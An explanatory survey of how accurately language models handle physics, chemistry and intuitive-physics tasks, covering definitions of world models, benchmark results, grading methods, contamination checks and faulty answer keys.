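# How accurately language models model physics, chemistry and biology

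## What it would mean for a language model to model the physical world

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they also take images or video as input. These systems solve university physics problems, rank the shapes of a molecule by stability and comment on laboratory procedures. Researchers disagree about whether they do this using an internal representation of how objects and substances behave, patterns in what people have written about them, or a mixture that differs from one subject to the next. The answer affects how much a model can contribute to useful or dangerous work with real materials.

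Skeptics argue that language models have no world model, and that a system without one cannot predict what its actions will do and so cannot plan competently in the physical world. The computer scientist Yann LeCun called such systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar case in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) quotes his argument that text is a projection of the world and that a network that predicts text well learns a world model. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "world model" means.

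### Definitions of a world model

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can use to predict what will happen, including what will happen after an action. Other definitions ask for more or for less. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and settles on a broad meaning: any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. LeCun's version is narrower. It takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. In the notation that Zhu uses, such a model estimates

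p(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, e),

the probability of each possible next state, given the present state s, the action a and the environment e. For a ball on a table, the state includes the ball's position and velocity, the action might be a push, and the environment includes the height of the table and the strength of gravity.

Marcus requires a stable and updatable record of a set of entities, like the board position that a chess program stores and revises after every move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) leaves out actions and focuses on what experimenters can check. It says a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. The model counts as learned only if that state is harder to read from the raw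 input. A network could meet this standard by encoding where a ball is, and still fail LeCun's because it has no way to predict where the ball will be later.

Under this definition, correct answers alone are weak evidence of a model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, but, as the three authors point out, it would be unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Drawing on the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, Mitchell uses the solar system to explain two cases between a look-up table and a full simulation. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a mechanical model, reproduces the planets' motion but can't show how they would move if the Sun were heavier. The same distinctions apply to a ball that rolls off a table. A look-up table holds the answers to old exam questions about it, and a map holds the positions of the ball, table and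 floor. An orrery reproduces this one fall, but only a simulator can also calculate where the ball would land if the table were on the Moon.

Competent action does not prove that a system has a world model either. Zhu distinguishes a world model from a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the system's observations and goal. A robot could use a trained policy to push balls into cups without explicitly predicting where any of them will land.

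### Recall, calculation, recognition and action

People who argue about physical understanding often conflate four abilities: recalling a fact, calculating with it, recognising it in a scene and using it in action. The example of a ball rolling off a table 0.8 m high at 1.5 m/s can show the difference. If air resistance is negligible, the ball falls a height h in a time t = √(2h/g), where g is 9.81 m/s², so it lands after about 0.40 s. Its horizontal speed stays constant, so it lands 1.5 × 0.404, or about 0.61 m, from the edge.

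A language model can answer some physics questions by recall. For example, this ball reaches the floor at the same time as one dropped from the same height at the same moment. That answer is in many textbooks, and a model can repeat it without being able to work out where the ball lands. Such recall can depend on wording. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is still useful to reword a question without changing the physics and check whether a model's answer stays the same.

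**Calculation.** The model now gets the height and speed in words and has to find the distance. It could correctly state that sideways motion does not affect the fall, but then enter the sideways speed of 1.5 m/s into the equation as a downward speed. It would then calculate that the ball lands after 0.28 s, only 0.42 m away.

In **recognition**, the model gets a video and has to extract the numbers from it. If the 0.8 m table spans 400 pixels, each pixel represents 2 mm, and a ball beside it that crosses 750 pixels in a second moves at 1.5 m/s. Models often fail at this stage on problems that they can solve from text. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 physics problems in four versions each, from text alone to a single picture that contains everything. GPT-5.4 solved 67.4% of the text versions and 53.0% of the full pictures, while 100 Chinese high-school students,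 who worked on a smaller subset, scored 54.0% and 56.0%. Of the problems that the model had solved in text, it solved only 64.8% as pictures, so hard physics cannot account for its lower score on pictures. *PhysicsMind* (2026) similarly reports that several models correctly stated that a hanging object turns until its centre of mass lies below the pivot, but gave the wrong direction of rotation because they misjudged where the mass was in the image.

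However, the cause of a wrong answer can differ between models. *Lost in Perception* (2026) retested each model on the physics problems it had missed when it saw the image, this time supplying the correct visual information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the problems it had missed and LLaMA-4 Maverick solved 7%, so poor vision explains most of Gemini's errors but few of LLaMA's.

**Action.** Suppose a cup stands on the floor 0.50 m from the table. To land the ball in it, a system has to work backwards to the required speed of about 1.24 m/s, push the ball to that speed, watch the result and correct the next attempt. *DeepPHY* (2025) found that the models of its time had trouble turning physical knowledge they could describe into precise control. Eight multimodal models had similar trouble in *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026), where they chose the targets and movements of a simulated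 robot in 60 tasks, such as fitting a cutting board into a narrow slot. Claude Fable 5.2 did best and completed 13. The models were also asked questions about each episode, and in 347 of the 480 episodes the model answered all of them correctly. In 249 of those 347 episodes (71.8%), it earned no credit for the physical task. The share with no credit across all 480 episodes was 76.3%, so the models did only slightly better at the task when they answered every question correctly.

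Most of those questions are about which objects are where, so the gap is more between describing a scene and acting in it than between knowing physics and acting. The scores also depend on the robot's reach and the available commands, so a zero does not prove that the model lacked physical knowledge. A model can also succeed at a task and still answer a related question wrongly. GPT-6.1-Sol built a stable tower of three objects, then gave the wrong answer when asked which stacking order is the most stable, though it built the tower in only one of two runs.

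### Kinds of evidence

Some researchers study these abilities by training probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activity as input and show what information that activity contains. Others work with protocols, the written procedures for laboratory experiments.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written problems | Recall and calculation | Whether the model would find the same quantities in a real scene |
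| Pictures and videos | Recognition, and prediction of the next event | Why an answer is wrong, unless researchers test vision and reasoning separately |
| Molecular coordinates | Judgement of shapes that arrive as bare numbers | Whether a correct ranking comes from physics or from a chemical rule of thumb |
| Probes of internal activity | That the network holds information about the world | That the model uses it, unless a change to the information also changes the output |
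| Faulty protocols | Detection of errors in a written procedure | Whether the corrected procedure works at the bench |
| Raw data and choice of experiments | Interpretation of results and selection of a next step | How the model copes when samples or instruments misbehave |
| Simulated robots | Use of physical knowledge in action | Success with real objects |
| Trials with people in laboratories | Whether access to a model changes what people achieve | What the model could do alone |

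A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) found that multimodal models did little better than guessing at judging whether filmed events obeyed principles such as gravity. Probes showed that the part of the model that processes images often retained the relevant information, but the part that produces language failed to use it.

### How to read a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Its scores mean little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Random guessing would average 50% on a question with two options, such as whether a ball lands nearer or farther than half a metre, and 25% on a question with four. No model in *Pixels to Principles* exceeded 54%, which is close to chance.

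An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same tasks under stated conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, notes beside its *CritPt Benchmark* results that experts with doctorates reach 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, while skilled non-experts reach 34%, even with access to the web. Many human baselines come from non-specialists, and the test conditions can matter more than the score. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had models and people estimate sizes, speeds and accelerations from short videos. The scoring gives partial credit, so an estimate of 1.25 m/s for the ball at 1.5 m/s would earn 80 points out of 100. People averaged 55.6 and the best model, ChatGPT-5.1, averaged 53.1. However, the people judged by eye, and a program that measured the pixels could in principle calculate the exact answer, so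 coming close to the human score is a modest achievement.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A problem about a table 0.8 m high is likely to appear in a textbook, so a model might reproduce the answer, 0.61 m, from memory. To avoid this, test designers can change the numbers or write new problems. The Decoder reports that the physicists who created CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, used unpublished problems. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank molecular shapes by stability from the coordinates of the atoms. They rotated every set of coordinates, included two molecules whose shapes appear in no public data, and checked separately that the models could not recall the published energies.

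It is harder to exclude shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on most test items without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Mitchell describes an image classifier that tended to label skin lesions malignant when a ruler lay beside them, because rulers appeared more often in its training pictures of malignant lesions. In physics, a model can use familiarity with ordinary sizes and speeds as a shortcut. When Li and colleagues removed the videos from a subset of their questions, ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 39.0, against 56.1 with the videos. They also kept the videos but multiplied the measurement supplied in the prompt by factors from 0.001 to 700. If the prompt gave the table's height as 8 m, for example, the same video would imply a ball moving at 15 m/s, and a model that measured the video would give that speed. With the altered measurements, ChatGPT-5.1's score fell to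 15.4. Part of that drop may reflect resistance to absurd inputs, but together the two experiments show that much of the original score did not depend on measuring the video. Training can also strengthen shortcuts. When Xiang and colleagues masked every image in a set of training problems, the training still raised scores on problems with visible images.

Scores also depend on who or what does the work. A model alone has only the question and its own computation, while a model with tools can write a short program that simulates the ball, so some of the physics is in the software. Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt problems without such tools, but the revised version, CritPt v2, lets models execute code, so a score on one is weak evidence of a score on the other. A model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task is working as an agent. A person using a model can measure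 the table, watch the ball and reject an answer of 6 m, or can trust the answer and put the cup in the wrong place. The score a model gets alone does not determine uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet.

### Why the date of a result matters

When The Decoder reported the first CritPt scores in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1% and GPT-5.1 was second with 4.9%. In November 2026 the same tester, Artificial Analysis, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%, nearly four times the earlier best. Models' rankings of molecular shapes changed even more. Among the 28 models that Semakin and colleagues compared, those from 2024 and early 2025 generally ordered the shapes almost at random, scoring near 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, close to the 0.72 of a general-purpose force field,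 a standard method for estimating molecular energies.

A failure from 2024 or 2025 is therefore not evidence about the models of late 2026. We also can't assume that newer models would pass, because progress has been uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, leads on CritPt but left 47 of the 60 robot tasks unfinished. If nobody has repeated an old test, we don't know how current models would score on it.

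## Written problems in physics and chemistry

Most published scores in physics and chemistry come from written problems, which test recall and calculation rather than the ability to judge a filmed scene or rank the shapes of a molecule. A computer can check the answers, so researchers can test dozens of models on thousands of problems at low cost. The scores depend heavily on how the computer marks the answers.

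### How computers grade the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade because a program only has to compare a letter with the answer key, but the grading can still go wrong. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested models on about 4,100 school-level chemistry questions. Qwen3-8B scored 13.8% on the hardest multiple-choice questions. Guessing among the four options would average 25%, so ignorance of chemistry can't explain the score. The grading program may have failed to find an answer in much of the model's output.

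Numerical answers raise a different problem, because an answer can be nearly right. Some graders accept only an exact match with the key, and others allow a tolerance. Baranwal and Vyas use both. Their tolerance rule accepts an answer ŷ when the key is y if

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.1 × (|y| + |ŷ|)/2,

which means that the two numbers may differ by up to 10% of their average.

Suppose a chemist wants 250 mL of a 0.10 M solution of table salt, where M means moles per litre. This takes 0.250 × 0.10 = 0.025 moles of salt. One mole weighs 58.44 g, so the answer is 1.46 g. The tolerance rule accepts anything from 1.32 g to 1.61 g. The table shows how the two methods grade four possible answers.

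| Answer | How a model might get it | Exact match | 10% tolerance | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 g | Correct calculation | Right | Right | None |
| 1.5 g | Rounds too early | Wrong | Right | 3% |
| 2.92 g | Uses 500 mL | Wrong | Wrong | Factor of 2 |
| 1,460 g | Reads millilitres as litres | Wrong | Wrong | Factor of 1,000 |

An exact-match score doesn't show how large the errors were or whether anyone would notice them. If the correct answer to a problem is 1.46 g of salt in a quarter of a litre of water, exact-match grading counts 1.5 g and 1,460 g as one error each. A person who tried to follow the answer of 1,460 g would soon realise something was wrong, because that much water dissolves only about 90 g of salt. But 2.92 g would dissolve easily and make a solution twice as strong as intended.

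Researchers can learn more about how large errors are by varying the tolerance. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 350 chemistry calculations. Grok-3 got about 38% right at a strict tolerance and about 68% at the loosest one, so roughly half of its wrong answers were fairly close. The top model, o3, went from just over 42% to more than 80%.

A badly designed tolerance can let huge errors through. In one of these problems, the answer key gave 3.548 × 10<sup>−27</sup> and Gemma-3-27B answered 3.54 × 10<sup>−24</sup>, about a thousand times too large. The approximate grader accepted the answer because the difference between two such small numbers is tiny.

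Xie and colleagues also graded every answer with xVerify, a small language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. It has the opposite weakness, and accepted Grok-4's answer of −34.2 when the key was 34.2 in a problem about the free energy of two proteins binding to each other. The sign of a free energy change shows which way a process tends to go, so accepting this answer was harmless only if Grok-4 was describing the reverse process. Several strong models scored higher with xVerify than with the approximate grader, which Xie and colleagues attribute to self-correction. This is doubtful, because xVerify grades finished answers, which the models can't revise. More likely, the two graders differ in which answers they accept.

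**Symbolic answers.** Physics problems often ask for a formula, which a model can write in many equivalent ways. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, published one full example from their benchmark. In its first part, a quantum computer prepares two pairs of qubits, its basic units of information, with one error-prone operation for each pair. The operation fails with probability p, and a failure produces one of 15 equally likely errors. Three of the 15 leave the pair unchanged, so each pair comes out right with probability 1 − 12p/15, and both do with probability

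(1 − 12p/15)².

A model might instead write 1 − 8p/5 + 16p²/25, which is equal. The CritPt grader uses algebra software to check for this. When a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model has to return a short program, and the grader tests it on inputs that physicists chose. If an answer has several parts, the model has to get all of them right.

A grader can also give partial credit for a formula. In *PHYBench* (2025), Qiu, Guo and colleagues count how many changes it would take to turn a model's formula into the correct one, so a long derivation with one slip near the end still earns credit. However, a formula that looks almost right can give a result that is far off. If a model swaps h and g in √(2h/g), the time the ball takes to fall from the table, it gets 4.95 s instead of 0.40 s.

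### Physics: from undergraduate problems to research

Undergraduate physics problems were still hard for models in early 2025. *UGPhysics* (Xu et al., 2025) contains 5,520 of them, each in English and Chinese, and the best model, o1-mini, solved 49.8%. PHYBench has 500 new problems, ranging from high-school to olympiad level. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.9% of them, while human experts solved 61.9%. Both models are now long out of date.

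Some benchmarks from this period make models look worse than they were. PhysUniBench, another undergraduate set, excludes questions that models could already solve. Models scored between about 17% and 37% on the remaining questions. FirstPrinciples notes that this selection makes overall accuracy look disproportionately low. Scores on such a set can still help compare models, but they don't show what share of ordinary undergraduate physics the models can do.

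Olympiad results improved quickly. In 2025 Physics Supernova, an agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.5 out of 30 on the theory exam at that year's International Physics Olympiad, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants. In February 2026 Google reported gold-medal-level results for Gemini 3 Deep Think on the written parts of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. These results don't cover the 20-point experimental exam that human contestants also take at the physics olympiad.

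CritPt is much harder. More than 50 physicists based its 71 challenges on their own research, and each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average. The physicists compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Some challenges change the assumptions of a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others require a step that a paper leaves out.

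The physicists also tried to prevent lucky guesses. Many famous results in physics are simple numbers such as 0, 1/2 or π, so they asked for quantities with less predictable values. When they needed a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be correct. With five such questions, random guessing would succeed once in 32 tries on average.

In the first tests, GPT-5 solved an average of 5.7% of the 70 challenges whose answers are secret, and no other model exceeded 2%. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 five attempts at each challenge, and it reliably solved only three, getting them right at least four times. It scored zero when it had to answer without reasoning first.

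To find out where models fail, Zhu and colleagues divided the challenges into smaller steps. GPT-5 solved 15.3% of these steps when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20.0% when the researchers gave it the correct answer to each previous step. Most of the steps were therefore too hard for it even when it had no earlier mistakes to build on.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 35.7% without tools, or about 25 of the 70 challenges. This is roughly six times GPT-5's score, also without tools. More computation would probably not raise the score much further. According to Artificial Analysis, the model scored 32.9% at its "high" effort setting, 35.7% at the next setting up, and 35.4% at the maximum.

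### Chemistry: knowledge and calculation

The best-known comparison with human chemists uses ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions. In *Are large language models superhuman chemists?* (2024), Mirza, Alampara and colleagues gave some of the questions to 19 chemists and found that the best models outscored the best chemist on average. The questions cover more specialties than any one chemist knows well, so the comparison favours models trained on a wide range of text. The models also did poorly on some basic tasks and often expressed too much confidence in wrong answers.

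Many ChemBench questions test knowledge or simple inference. Xie and colleagues argue that calculation is a separate ability, and they created QCBench to measure it. They took 250 problems from earlier benchmarks, including ChemBench, and the rest from university textbooks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% on ChemBench, close to the leader, but only 27.4% on QCBench, where it ranked 19th of 24 models. The QCBench leader, o3, scored 46.8%.

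The table gives the average score of all 24 models in each of QCBench's seven subfields, using the approximate grader.

| Subfield | Problems | Average score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 25 | 25.3% | 40.0% |
| Polymer | 12 | 27.1% | 37.5% |
| Biological and organic | 25 | 29.8% | 54.7% |
| General | 16 | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| Physical | 187 | 35.0% | 52.7% |
| Quantum | 39 | 35.0% | 52.6% |
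| Inorganic | 46 | 51.1% | 64.5% |

Analytical chemistry measures what a sample contains. Xie and colleagues suggest that its problems are hard for models because they combine long calculations with an understanding of experimental procedures such as titration. The polymer result is less certain, since a single problem changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

The evidence that accuracy falls with difficulty also depends on how difficulty is measured. When Xie and colleagues measured it by the length of a problem, o3 did better on difficult problems (48.7%) than on medium ones (43.2%). They then had another language model, Qwen3-Max, rate the problems again, and o3 scored 57.4% on easy problems, 42.7% on medium ones and 38.0% on difficult ones. This makes more sense, but it partly shows that language models find the same problems hard, and a chemist might rate them differently.

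ChemPro is a better test of what makes a problem difficult. Its easiest questions come from online quizzes, the middle levels from Indian school textbooks, and the hardest from JEE Main, an entrance exam for engineering colleges. The exam has the same syllabus as the textbooks for the last two years of school, but models scored an average of 13 percentage points lower on exam questions than on questions from those textbooks. Baranwal and Vyas therefore conclude that the exam questions are harder because of how they combine steps and conditions.

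ChemPro tested 40 models that anyone can download and several older OpenAI models. Larger models did better, but they too were less accurate on the exam questions than on the textbook questions. The strongest models with 7 to 10 billion parameters got 53% to 62% of the multiple-choice exam questions right, and the strongest with about 70 billion got 68% to 71%. OpenAI's o1 got 76%, down from 85% on the textbook questions. The top 100 students typically score 97% to 100% on the chemistry part of such exams. They didn't take ChemPro itself, and they are the best of a huge number of candidates, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to a normal expert baseline.

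Baranwal and Vyas describe four common types of failure:

- The model loses its way in problems with more than three consecutive steps, even when it can do each step separately.
- It sets up a calculation correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake.
- It overlooks or fails to combine conditions from different parts of the question, especially in organic reactions.
- It converts units wrongly.

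Models scored lowest in organic chemistry on the exam questions, with 50.1% on multiple choice and 45.5% on calculations. Inorganic chemistry was by far the easiest subfield in QCBench, but it had the second-lowest score on the exam calculations, below physical chemistry. A low score in one subfield may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the subject.

These results all come from models of 2025 or earlier. For current models, the closest comparison is GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test on which experts with doctorates score 65%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists 96.0% for that model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five others. These scores differ by at most about seven of the 198 questions, so the test can no longer separate the leading models. On MedChemBench, an internal OpenAI chemistry test, GPT-6 Astra scored 49.3%, only slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6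 Sol's 47.4%.

### What changes when a model can run code

A model that can write and run programs doesn't have to do its own arithmetic. Running code raised GPT-5's score on CritPt from 5.7% to 10.6%, and adding web access raised it to 12.6%. GPT-5 solved three challenges in at least four of five attempts with neither tool, six with code, and seven with both.

The quantum computing example shows why code can help so much. The full challenge has five operations, and each can go right or produce any of 15 errors, so there are 16<sup>5</sup>, or about a million, combinations. A program can check them all, while a model without code has to find a clever argument and then keep track of long polynomials. GPT-5 failed this challenge in all five attempts without tools, solved it in four of five with code, and solved it in two of five with code and web search. Five attempts are too few to show that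 searching made it worse, but the physicist who reviewed its work noted that it often retrieved far too much material before judging whether the material was relevant.

In ChemPro, Baranwal and Vyas tested ChemCrow, an agent that gives GPT-4o a set of chemistry tools, and found that the tools did not help. ChemCrow scored 68% on the hardest multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o alone scored 71%. They take this as evidence that tools don't fix the underlying weakness in reasoning. But they gave ChemCrow only multiple-choice questions, and arithmetic and unit errors matter most in the numerical problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether tools help with calculation.

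Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes, but no tool can help if the model sets up the problem incorrectly. If the model enters the volume of the salt solution as 250 litres, the program will multiply correctly and return 1,461 g. The mistake will remain unless the model also checks whether the result is plausible.

Newer tests let models use code from the start. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from several sciences, which a model completes by running commands and programs on a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. The gain is much larger than on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94.6%.

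### Contamination and altered problems

Xie and colleagues checked QCBench for contamination by comparing its problems with about 5,000 texts from three other datasets. The share of problems flagged as suspicious ranged from 54.6% with the loosest matching criterion to 0.3% with the strictest. Many of the matches were stock phrases such as "what is the oxidation state of". The search didn't cover the models' training data. Some contamination is likely, since most of QCBench comes from public benchmarks and the rest from standard textbooks.

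Another method is to test the model directly. Baranwal and Vyas gave GPT-4o the beginnings of questions to see whether it would complete them, and also reworded questions and changed their numbers or formulas. They found signs of possible exposure in about 8% of cases. This estimate applies only to GPT-4o, because other models have different training data.

One of their criteria also seems backwards, because it treats a large change in the answer after a small change in the question as a sign of memorisation. If the volume in the salt problem changes from 250 mL to 500 mL, the answer should double to 2.92 g. A model that still answers 1.46 g may have memorised the original solution.

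Changing the numbers is the simplest alteration, but a model can pass by remembering the method. A harder version changes the situation. If the chemist already has 250 mL of 0.05 M salt solution and wants to bring it to 0.10 M, only 0.73 g more salt is needed, ignoring the small change in volume. A model that overlooks the salt already in the solution and solves the standard problem will again answer 1.46 g.

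CritPt uses newly written problems and keeps the answers to 70 of its 71 challenges secret. A developer who wants to test a model has to submit answers to all 70 at once. The server returns only the overall score and accepts at most ten submissions a day, so finding the right answers by trial and error would be slow. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the CritPt solutions among the data it withholds to make it harder for AI companies to game its tests. Companies can still train their models on similar problems, but that is closer to teaching the models physics than to giving them the answers.

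### Faulty answer keys

Some correct answers are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. One of ChemPro's published examples asks how many moles of electrons are in 2 moles of fluoride ions. A fluoride ion has 10 electrons, so the answer is 20 moles. The key gives 2.0, which includes only the electrons the ions gained. The model's answer, 1.2044 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is the number of ions, so it was also wrong, but an answer of 20 would have been marked wrong too.

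An answer key can also be correct when the published solution contains mistakes. Another ChemPro example asks for the total number of atoms in three molecules, which have 5, 7 and 6 atoms. The published solution gives 6, 7 and 5, but the two mistakes cancel, so the total of 18 is correct. A grader that checks only the final answer would give full credit to a model that made the same mistakes.

The best-known audit of answer keys examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI models. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. It estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the answers. One question asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002,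 and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, which decayed almost at once, and it may not be a gas. The exam's creators later did their own review and estimated that about 18% of the answers in these subjects were disputed.

The exam includes only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This helps to explain such high numbers, because a question with a faulty key nearly always passes that filter. If 5% of the submitted questions have a faulty key and models can solve 80% of the others, the filter keeps all of the faulty questions and a fifth of the sound ones, or 19% of all submissions. Faulty questions then make up 5/24, or about 21%, of the final set. Any benchmark that drops the questions models can solve, as PhysUniBench did, runs the same risk.

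If 29% of the keys are wrong, a perfect chemist would score only about 71% on those questions. This makes the best current models' scores hard to interpret. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on the whole exam and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, but some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. Artificial Analysis now also uses HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions. Expert-written mathematics problems have needed similar corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

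## Predicting events in filmed and simulated scenes

A person who watches a ball roll towards the edge of a table expects it to fall, even without the height and speed that a written problem would supply. Intuitive physics is made up of such everyday expectations, for example that objects fall, persist when hidden and do not pass through each other. Researchers test models for these expectations with text, video, still pictures and simulators. A model can fail because it misses something in the scene, doesn't know how objects behave or can't work out what follows. A score alone doesn't separate these causes, so identifying the cause depends on how the test is designed.

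### Everyday physics in text

Early tests for language models, such as PIQA (2020), PROST (2021) and NEWTON (2023), used written questions without a filmed or simulated scene. PIQA has about 20,000 two-option questions, and Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysMent* that each question contains everything a model needs to answer it. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, group all three tests as tests of everyday tasks, such as picking up objects or cutting fruit.

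Suppose a question asks whether a marble is more likely to stay put on a tray or on a ramp. A model could answer correctly because it represents how round objects behave on slopes, or because sentences about marbles and ramps usually contain the word "roll", and its score would be the same either way. Rewording the question can show that a model depends on particular phrases, as Yildirim and Paul showed with their spheres and cubes, but a model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen most natural wordings. The writer of the question has also identified the marble and the ramp and left out everything irrelevant, which the model would have to do itself if it were shown the scene.

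### Possible events and impossible twins

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them a possible event and a nearly identical impossible one, and measure how long they look at each. If an infant looks longer at the impossible event, that suggests the event violated an expectation. Researchers now use this violation-of-expectation design to test AI models.

In one video, for example, a ball rolls off a table and falls. In the impossible version, the ball continues through the air at table height. A model could identify the impossible video just because balls in its training videos usually fall, so the designers add a second pair with a longer table. In that pair, the ball that stays level is possible, and the ball that drops through the table is impossible. Each path is possible once and impossible once, so a model that always picks the falling ball as the possible one scores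 50%.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic videos in sets of four. They test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and colour, move without jumps, and don't pass through each other. In many videos the camera turns away or something hides the object, so the viewer has to remember it. Multimodal models answered whether each video was plausible. Three people rated each video on a four-point scale, and the majority view counted as the human answer.

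The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows results on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes.

| Model | Type | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | Multimodal | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Multimodal | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multimodal | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
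| VideoMAEv2 | Video prediction | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Video prediction | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| V-JEPA | Video prediction | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video prediction | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

These scores slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result on the main set. Even so, no model came close to the human score.

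It is harder to say why the models failed, because a wrong answer could mean either that a model missed the event or that it detected the event but did not recognise it as odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64% on the simplest scenes and 54% on the most realistic ones, so it may have missed some events in cluttered scenes. Clutter is unlikely to explain its errors on the simplest scenes, which showed a few coloured shapes on a plain background. People scored about 96% on both kinds of scene. The multimodal models also received only a sample of the frames, which may have left out the decisive moment.

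The multimodal models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did better on a related task with real footage. In *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models picked the frame that comes next in a video. GPT-5.5 was right 72.5% of the time with three options and 70.5% with six. It put three later frames in the correct order 72% of the time, but four frames only 40.5% of the time. Part of that drop is due to chance level falling from 16.7% to 4.2%, since three frames have 6 possible orders and four have 24. A common mistake among the models was to choose a frame that showed the right outcome too early. In a video of a hairdryer pointed at paper, one model chose a frame in which the paper had already blown far away instead of one in which it was starting to flutter.

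### What a video model's surprise measures

V-JEPA 2, the best model in the table, is a video model, not a language model. Like its predecessor V-JEPA, it learns by filling in missing parts of videos. An encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor uses this to estimate the representation of the missing part. V-JEPA can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves, whereas a pixel predictor such as VideoMAEv2 has to reproduce the colour of every missing point.

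To test such a model, researchers let it predict the next part of a video and measure how wrong it was. They call this error surprise. In the notation that Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) use in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, the surprise for a video x is

S(x) = d( p(f<sub>C</sub>(x)), f<sub>T</sub>(x) ),

where f<sub>C</sub> gives the representation of the frames so far, p is the predictor, f<sub>T</sub> gives the representation of the frames that actually follow, and d is the distance between the two. If the ball hovers beyond the edge of the table and the model has predicted a fall, S should be large. The video with the higher S in each pair counts as the model's choice of the impossible one.

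*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) compared V-JEPA with other models on three older tests. V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks. One co-author, LeCun, argues that AI systems should learn about the world from video in this way.

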